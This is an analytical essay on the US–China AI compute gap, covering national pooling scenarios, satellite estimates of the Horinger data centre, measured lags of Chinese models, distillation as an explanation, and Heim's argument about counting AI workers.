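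| American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Top five developers combined | 2.8 to 1 |
| Average of the top five | ByteDance's Seed | 3.9 to 1 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | ByteDance's Seed | 5.1 to 1 |
| Average of the top five | Average of the top five | 10.5 to 1 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Average of the top five | 14 to 1 |
| Average of the top five | DeepSeek | 39 to 1 |
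| OpenAI or Anthropic | DeepSeek | 51 to 1 |

To judge which country can give one project the most compute, the right comparison is between the two leaders, and OpenAI has about 5 times as much as Seed. DeepSeek, the usual choice for showing how little compute a good model needs, has only a tenth of Seed's. Parrack uses a lower ratio, about 3.5 to 1, for a leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart. The ratio between the leaders is below the national ratio of 8.1 to 1 because Seed's share of China's compute is about 1.6 times OpenAI's share of America's. China's compute is thus already somewhat more concentrated at the top, even without a national project.

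Merging the five leading Chinese developers would pool about 650,000 B300-equivalents, more than half of them from Seed. OpenAI alone would still have 2.8 times as much. To pool more, the Chinese government would have to take over chips that now belong to cloud companies, telecoms operators and smaller firms. Pilz and Khan's national ratios imply, very roughly, that data centres in China hold 1.9 million B300-equivalents. Pooling two-thirds of those would give about 1.25 million, and OpenAI would have 1.4 times as much. The AI Futures calculation therefore comes out nearly the same with late 2026 figures, because China's share and the American leader's share have both turned out lower than the group expected and the two errors roughly cancel.

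The pooling argument is worse for the United States if we count only the compute used to build better models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. If that split still holds, about 900,000 of its 1.8 million B300-equivalents go into building better models. A Chinese project with 1.25 million B300-equivalents and no customers would then have more compute for that purpose than OpenAI.

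The United States could respond, however. OpenAI could move chips from serving users to research, though it would lose revenue. If the five leading American developers pooled their compute, they would have 6.85 million B300-equivalents, 5.5 times as much as the Chinese project. If both countries pool the same fraction of their compute, the ratio between the pools equals the ratio of the national totals. Pooling therefore helps China only as long as the United States does not pool too. Parrack lists this case as the first objection to relying on the American compute advantage.

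### The largest sites

A large training run needs many closely linked chips, so the size of the biggest data centres also affects what one project can do. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI sites in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

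The estimate for Horinger comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat they could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and three of those showed signs of running, including moving fans and what looked like water vapour. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures, allowing four months for installation, to work out which chips would fill the racks. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% range for the whole site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million, so it could have anywhere from 8 to 31 times as much compute as Horinger.

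Horinger also provides less computing per megawatt and per dollar than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives its power as 170 megawatts and its cost as $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 draws 5.6 times the power and has 14 times the compute, or about 2.5 times as much per megawatt. At its projected full size of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would cost $58 billion, Epoch AI (2026) estimates, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Horinger should grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would make it about one-thirteenth the size of a completed Colossus 2.

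A few other Chinese sites are of similar size. Cottier and Bye name two, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a newer site in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards. If those cards are as fast as the 910C, the site has about 76,000 H100-equivalents.

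The ratio between the two countries' largest sites, 14 to 1, is close to the 11 to 1 ratio for all the compute located in them, so China is evidently not making up for its smaller total by building fewer and bigger data centres. However, the compute at one site can differ from the compute available to one project. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2, and a developer can run experiments at several sites at once because most experiments are far smaller than a final training run.

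### Whether China is pooling its compute

Chinese officials do talk about pooling compute, but they mean sharing it through a marketplace. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform meant to "centrally pool" the nation's computing resources. It links platforms in 31 provincial-level regions and lets more than 10,000 business users choose among over 200 providers. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) presents the larger plan as a decades-long effort to make computing as easy to get as electric light.

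A marketplace like this spreads compute among more users, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures scenario requires. It might still make a later takeover easier, because officials would know where the chips are and have software for sending work to them. That is speculation, and there is no public sign that the government is using the network for a single frontier project.

China's AI industry remains divided among many companies. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators. The strongest sign of concentration in its data is that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of national capacity, although those data centres also do ordinary computing. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, trains its own large models. The AI Futures Project expected the pooling of compute to begin in 2026, but as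 far as outsiders can tell, it has not. A secret project is possible, but it would be hard to divert more than a million B300-equivalents from paying customers unnoticed.

Those customers give the government one reason to hesitate. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, and chips that go to a national project cannot serve them. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba also train models in Southeast Asia. Beijing cannot simply requisition chips there. A merger would also end the competition among Chinese laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of capable Chinese ones and treats the number of Chinese companies as China's strength.

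Different types of chips do not combine well in training, because chips repeatedly exchange results and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. China's stock is so mixed that nobody could run most of it as a single training cluster. A national project could partly work around this by training on the largest uniform clusters, running finished models on the H20s and using the smaller clusters for experiments.

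Software is another obstacle to using Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Developers who move from Nvidia to Huawei have to rewrite and optimise their code, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

Chinese companies are overcoming this problem at moderate scale. ByteDance has completed the first and longest stage of training for its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, as Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) reported in December. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, Meituan's cluster was equivalent to about 15,000 B300s, just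 over 1% of the compute that a project with two-thirds of the compute in China would have to manage.

The technical obstacles would make a pooled project less efficient than its size suggests but would not prevent one. The larger obstacle is that the government would have to decide a single project is worth damaging its most successful technology companies. If it also wanted the chips in one place, it would need time to build, since each building at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction to full operation.

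## Why Chinese models stay close with less compute

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, although their developers have far less compute than OpenAI. If compute decided the contest, a tenfold difference in it should produce a large gap in model quality, and that gap should grow as American companies build more data centres. 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, as finding it "surprising" that the top closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

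Chinese models may stay close with less compute because compute matters less for model quality than its advocates claim. Alternatively, compute may matter a great deal, and Chinese developers may have found ways to benefit from American compute without owning it.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index from Epoch AI, has been American since 2023. Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

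The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, giving each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the test results. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

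By contrast, Stanford's 2026 AI Index, also from April, put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) also reported that the gap had largely closed.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, convinced some people that the American lead was gone. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Based on results like these, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

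Other analysts disagreed within days. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that K3 was six months behind, and at least four. He also reported the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

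Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in October, has a 64-day lag on Raschka's measure, compared with 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The table lists these figures with two from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses the Artificial Analysis index, and two from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as read by CAISI | About 2 |
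| | Artificial Analysis, by yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| | CAISI's own tests | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, by yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| | CAISI, hacking only | About 4 |
| | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, by Raschka | 3.1 |
| | Epoch AI's index, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
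| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, by Raschka | 2.1 |

### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. These were mainly well-known tests of mathematics, science and coding on which both models did well. On the other three, which tested hacking, abstract reasoning and moving software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI keeps the software-moving test private, and DeepSeek's own report included none of the three. The two models can therefore look level or far apart depending on which tests are included, and an average gap of 2.7% could mean almost any number of months.

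CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its eight-month figure is more trustworthy than one based on benchmarks a developer selected. But the figure still depends heavily on three tests.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, by scaling01's count. Developers can train models for such tasks. Users care about them, so a high score is meaningful, but it is a weaker guide to performance on the hardest problems. K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate measure covering 41 tasks, K3 never achieved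 the strongest form of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine, while the best American models achieved it in about 20.

User votes obscure differences in model quality even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Most people's questions are too easy to reveal the difference between the two models.

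The measured gap also depends heavily on timing, and it is smallest on the day of a Chinese launch. When K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other American model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

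Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests behind this index between versions. K3 scored 57 in July, while its better successor scored 55 in October. Raschka therefore uses the company's separate Progress Index.

K3.1 Pro looks weaker in ordinary use. Arena also runs Agent Arena, which ranks models by signs of success and failure in users' real sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

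Open models can get closer to closed ones in months while falling further behind in points. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 would be a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured the average lag at four months. Both figures could be right if the frontier had sped up to about 24 points a year. That is plausible, since scaling01 finds that Anthropic's models have been gaining 18 to 25 points a year, depending on whether one includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected users. As Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now," so a four-month lag in 2026 may be a larger difference in ability than a seven-month lag was in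 2024.

All these lags are backward-looking. A *forward-looking* lag measures how long China will take to reach today's American level, and it is longer than a backward-looking one if the leader is speeding up. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would need 8.6 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to match it on Epoch AI's index, and that Chinese models in general would need 11. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, after only 6.5 months. But that index overrates Chinese models, so the forecast may still be right.

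Public tests also don't cover unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before it was announced. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but they seem to spend less time on safety testing before release, which would make the lag between released models shorter than the real one.

Four to eight months is a fair summary for general ability in 2026, and two to three months for everyday coding and agent work.

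### What a tenfold gap should mean in months

A compute gap can be turned into time by asking how long the leader took to grow by that factor. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows *g*-fold a year. A developer with one *R*th of the leader's compute is then where the leader was

lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

ago. A common estimate for the years up to 2024 was growth of four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold, a tenfold gap is 12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or 20 months, and at fivefold it is 17.

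This leaves out algorithms, which keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. If they improve *a*-fold a year and everyone gets the improvements at once, the follower today has better methods than the leader had when it used the same amount of compute, so it matches a later American model than compute alone would suggest. The formula becomes 12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g* × *a*). With algorithms improving threefold a year, a tenfold compute gap puts the follower only 10 to 11 months behind.

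The growth rates have changed since. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025 but grew only about 2.6-fold in 2026. Total compute is only a stand-in for the size of training runs, which developers no longer publish. CNAS reports that better algorithms halve the required compute every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The table applies both sets of rates to several compute gaps.

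| Compute gap | Compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms stand still | Compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms threefold | Compute grows 2.6-fold, algorithms 2.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1 | 10 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 5 to 1 | 13 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 to 1 | 18 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 14 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months | 16 months |

When compute grows more slowly, a given compute gap corresponds to a longer lag, because the leader needed more time to open it. If American companies expanded their compute more slowly but kept their tenfold advantage, the formula would predict a longer Chinese lag.

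Scott Alexander's estimate falls in the same range. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. The result with shared algorithms is close to the low end of that range, and the result without them is 18 to 20 months. Alexander thinks most advances in one country quickly reach the other through diffusion or theft, which favours the low end.

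The observed lag is shorter than either. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is a good test because Epoch AI has estimated its training compute. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the formula predicts a lag of nearly 13 months. But K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put it about seven months behind. At those growth rates, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of less than 5 to 1, so Moonshot evidently made up for the remaining factor of three or so by some other means.

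The extra factor of three is rough, because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and the index score is uncertain by a few points. But the calculation already assumes that Moonshot gets every algorithmic advance as soon as anyone makes it, so whatever explains the extra factor must have helped Moonshot more than it helped the American companies.

### Three ways to catch up with less compute

*Keeping up with the GPTs* looks for advantages of this kind. It considers whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from their models.

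Chinese laboratories also invent better methods. DeepSeek devised a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another, and a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, that needs less compute. Moonshot's Attention Residuals change how information passes between a model's layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model using them matched a standard model with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot puts the total efficiency gain from K2 to K3 at about 2.5-fold.

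However, K3 came out a year after K2, and 2.5-fold a year is close to the pace of the whole field. Progress at that rate would keep Moonshot about as far behind as before.

Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute invent faster than the leaders. Scarcity may push them towards risky ideas that save a lot of compute. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions help most at large scale, where only the leaders can exploit them. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The modern Transformer-based language model, the laws relating scale to performance and the reasoning model all came from Google or OpenAI.

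**Copying the leaders' methods.** New methods spread fast. An academic team reproduced most of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with roughly half the compute, although its version was less accurate. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 used.

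Methods can also come from outside the leading labs. The attention mechanism in K3 derives from late-2024 academic work, and Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that he used a similar one in an open model at Ai2.

But the leaders can copy too, and Chinese laboratories make it easy by publishing their models and papers. A follower that learned a secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Copying does not remove the need for experiments either. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models, also called Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copying cannot make up for a tenfold gap. The formula above already accounts for copying.

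**Learning from the leaders' models.** Distillation is the best candidate for the missing factor, because it mainly helps the laboratory with the weaker model.

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek's own experiments. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family by training them on about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where R1 scored 97%. On GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science, it scored 62% to R1's 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which suggests that some of the gain is narrow skill at one kind of test.

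There is less evidence that distillation saves compute across a broad set of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed its rivals with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed overall by several-fold, and probably by less than tenfold.

Chinese companies have had plenty of data for distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used in its experiments.

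Commentators disagree about how much distillation contributed to K3. Lambert thinks it played at most a small part, and that K3 shows a Chinese laboratory solving the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason for K3's poor results at hacking. Fable refuses many requests to hack, so a laboratory that trained a model on its answers would have few to copy on that subject. Alternatively, Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking.

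K3.1 Pro cannot settle the matter, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it does show the limits of distillation as an explanation. Moonshot kept K3's base and added much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A developer has to build the practice tasks and supply the compute for such training itself, even if a stronger model helps with the grading.

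Stealing model weights would be more powerful than any of these methods, but the record of Chinese releases can be explained without it. Moonshot designed K3's architecture itself, so K3 is not a renamed American model. A laboratory that had Mythos Preview would also be unlikely to have struggled with break-ins that the best American models managed half the time. Theft matters more as a risk to future leads. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander considers it the strictest AI security rule in force.

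*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that these methods together narrow a tenfold gap several-fold but probably do not close it. If "several-fold" means three, a gap of 10 to 1 shrinks to 3.3 to 1, which is a lag of six or seven months according to the table. Epoch AI observes almost exactly that lag. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because "several-fold" could as reasonably mean two or five.

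The way laboratories divide their compute may also help Chinese models stay close. OpenAI has used about half of its compute to serve customers. Lambert points out that Chinese companies had fewer customers until recently, so they could use more of their chips for training. If a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's total compute used nearly all of it for research, its disadvantage in research compute would be only about fivefold. Lambert also argues that catching up takes less compute than exploring, because the leader has already shown which approach works and the follower can skip the ones that failed.

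### Where the shortage hurts

A country can be short of compute and still build one excellent model. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and can try fewer new products. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a much smaller stock is enough to train one. Export controls therefore do more damage to a whole industry than to any single training run.

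Heim wrote this in spring 2025, when he expected China to match American models within the year. That did not happen on Epoch AI's index. But the aftermath of K3's launch fits his analogy well. Moonshot had enough compute to build the third-best model in the world but not enough to sell it to everyone who wanted it. The company stopped accepting new subscriptions, and some users waited hours for a single response.

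Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. Researchers at Moonshot were shocked when Lambert told them that someone at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s' worth of compute to work with. Lin's account seems to conflict with Lambert's suggestion that Chinese companies have more compute to spare for training, but they may both be right, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and Moonshot was a start-up with few customers before K3.

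Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying around the same time that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". His company's GLM-5.2 later came within about six months of the frontier on CAISI's tests. If frontier scores were rising faster than before, the gap in ability could still have widened while the lag in months shrank. But developers who want more money and chips have a reason to stress how little they have.

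The shortage could eventually affect the flagship models too. Heim warned that controls would hurt more if training runs kept growing, because China would need far larger clusters to make up for slower chips. Moonshot has already used one of the easier ways to improve, which is to build a bigger model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size and doubts that Moonshot can make another such increase soon. The next increase will require much more compute if American laboratories are training models of 10 trillion parameters, as scaling01 reports from rumours and company statements.

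### Does compute matter less, or do model leads leak?

The case that compute matters less draws on comparisons between individual developers. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored the same on Epoch AI's index. This comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because R1 used reasoning and the listed version of Grok 3 did not. But in July 2026 Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, above SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, all of which have far more compute than any Chinese start-up. Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, released the best American open model in December, but that model was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

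Although these cases show that a company can waste a great deal of compute, they do not show that one can lead without it. No Chinese laboratory has held first place on Epoch AI's index since 2023, however good its researchers, and the companies at the top have been among those with the most compute. Google's weak period in the summer was short. By October, its newest model was level with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

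The steady lag is also compatible with the compute thesis, because a constant ratio of Chinese to American compute produces a constant lag. Chinese developers would fall further behind each year only if their compute shrank as a fraction of American compute, and Epoch AI's weak guess in April was that the overall ratio had not changed much. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert calls it a "remarkable testament" to the open laboratories that they have stayed 6 to 18 months behind on much smaller budgets, but a constant ratio could hold the lag at seven months even if compute matters enormously.

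Leakage from American models explains Chinese models' short lag better than the idea that compute is unimportant. Chinese models do best on public tests and on tasks where developers can collect good answers from American models, and worst on private tests and long, difficult jobs. We would expect this pattern if Chinese developers were learning from American products, but not if they had found a general substitute for compute.

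If this is right, the short lag is poor evidence that China is about to pass the United States. Distillation and copying help less as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. Only original methods or more compute can take a laboratory into first place. It also means that an American company has to keep paying for new models to hold a lead in quality, because its rivals get much of the benefit within a year at a lower price.

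American companies can slow the leak by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the revenue from them. The new American measures against distillation will partly test whether leakage explains why Chinese models stay close. If Chinese laboratories lose access to American models and the lag stays at four to eight months, their own skill must account for more of that closeness than Epoch AI thinks. A lag that grows towards a year would suggest that leakage was the main reason, but it could also mean that Chinese developers have less compute, because the same measures target smuggled and rented chips.

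## The argument from running AI at scale

In April 2025 Heim conceded that a big lead in compute does not necessarily bring a big lead in model quality, but he argued that compute would still matter. He thought parity between the best models would matter less than people feared, because the United States could still run far more AI than China.

### Heim's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Chinese models will match American ones, so model quality will not separate the two countries.
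2. AI systems can do cognitive work, much like a remote colleague.
3. The number of these "virtual employees" that an economy can deploy depends on its compute.
4. The United States has about ten times China's compute, so it can deploy about ten times as many.
5. The extra workers raise productivity and speed up innovation, which adds to national power, and the advantage compounds over time.

Heim qualifies his conclusion, writing that the compute advantage will be important "if leveraged strategically" and that deployment "might" be the true measure of leadership.

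The conclusion does not depend on the first step. If Chinese models remain four to eight months behind, the United States has better AI workers as well as more of them. The third and fourth steps are close to arithmetic, at least while chips are the limit on AI use. The second and fifth are much more doubtful.

### Counting AI workers

The number of AI workers a country can run at once is

AI workers = (inference compute × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

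Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Suppose American companies set aside 5 million H100-equivalents for inference. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so at 10% utilisation they deliver 10²¹ useful operations per second. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ per token. If an AI worker reads and writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 10¹³ operations per second, and the chips can run 100 million workers. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, China can run 10 million workers.

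These inputs are round numbers, and the true number of tokens per worker could be several times higher or lower. But the inputs cancel out of the ratio if both countries run the same model in the same way.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar calculation for the whole world. Because memory limits AI chip production, they used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips could be made and how many agents those chips could run. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. The choice of model can therefore change the number of agents by a factor of ten or more, which is as large as the gap between the two countries.

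The table shows how the example changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | American AI workers | Chinese AI workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries run the same model | 100 million | 10 million | 10 to 1 |
| China's model is three times cheaper to run | 100 million | 30 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| Same model, but each H20 counts as one H100 | 100 million | 17 million | 5.8 to 1 |
| Cheaper Chinese model and H20 adjustment | 100 million | 52 million | 1.9 to 1 |
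| Both countries run the cheaper model | 300 million | 30 million | 10 to 1 |

Chinese developers have worked hard to make models cheaper to run. Kyle Chan described several of their methods in April 2026 testimony to a House committee, which Brookings published. Besides DeepSeek's more efficient attention, the methods include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Moonshot's storage of Kimi K2 Thinking's weights as 4-bit numbers. American laboratories use similar techniques, but Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have fewer chips. American companies do not publish how many operations their models need, so outsiders cannot check whether China has anything like a threefold advantage.

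Even if it does, China can keep the advantage only by keeping the model secret. Once a Chinese company publishes the weights of an efficient model, American companies can run it too, on ten times as many chips. The last row of the table shows the result.

The third row reflects the problem of measuring inference in FLOP. When memory is the bottleneck, the formula should use memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, and bytes fetched per token instead of operations per token. Counting each of China's H20s as an H100 multiplies the stock in China by about 1.7, which cuts a tenfold American lead to just under sixfold if the American total stays the same.

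However, the American total might also rise. On Epoch AI's inference index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the world's capacity to run agents has grown much faster than rated compute. The newest hardware evidently gains a lot under this measure, and American companies own most of that hardware. Measuring by the index could therefore widen the gap, although measuring by bandwidth alone narrows it.

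The two countries may also devote different shares of their compute to inference. If the United States spent half of its compute on inference, as OpenAI does, and China spent three-quarters, a tenfold US lead in total compute would become a 6.7-to-1 lead in AI workers. But China would have less compute left for building its next models.

### Can many weaker agents replace a better one?

Heim counts all AI workers as equal, which would be reasonable if the models were equally capable. They aren't, so it matters how many workers running a weaker model it takes to match one running a stronger model.

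CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 gives a rough idea of this rate. GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 solves it about one time in 15. If ten copies of V4 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%, so on such a task ten copies of the weaker model can replace one copy of the better one.

This only works if someone can tell which of the ten answers is right. This is often easy with computer code, which a programmer can test, but much harder with a legal strategy or a business plan. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten tries are worth less than the calculation assumes.

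A country with a tenth of the chips is in a poor position to make this trade anyway. If the two models cost the same to run and each agent gets one try, the United States would complete 75 times as many of these tasks as China, because it has ten times the agents and each is 7.5 times as likely to succeed. The difference in quality hardly matters on easy tasks. When V4 succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.6% of the time, so the United States would complete about ten times as many, roughly in proportion to its number of agents.

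Quality counts for more when two sides compete directly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit from a small market inefficiency. Lawsuits are similar. The side with the better model may keep winning such contests even if its advantage is small.

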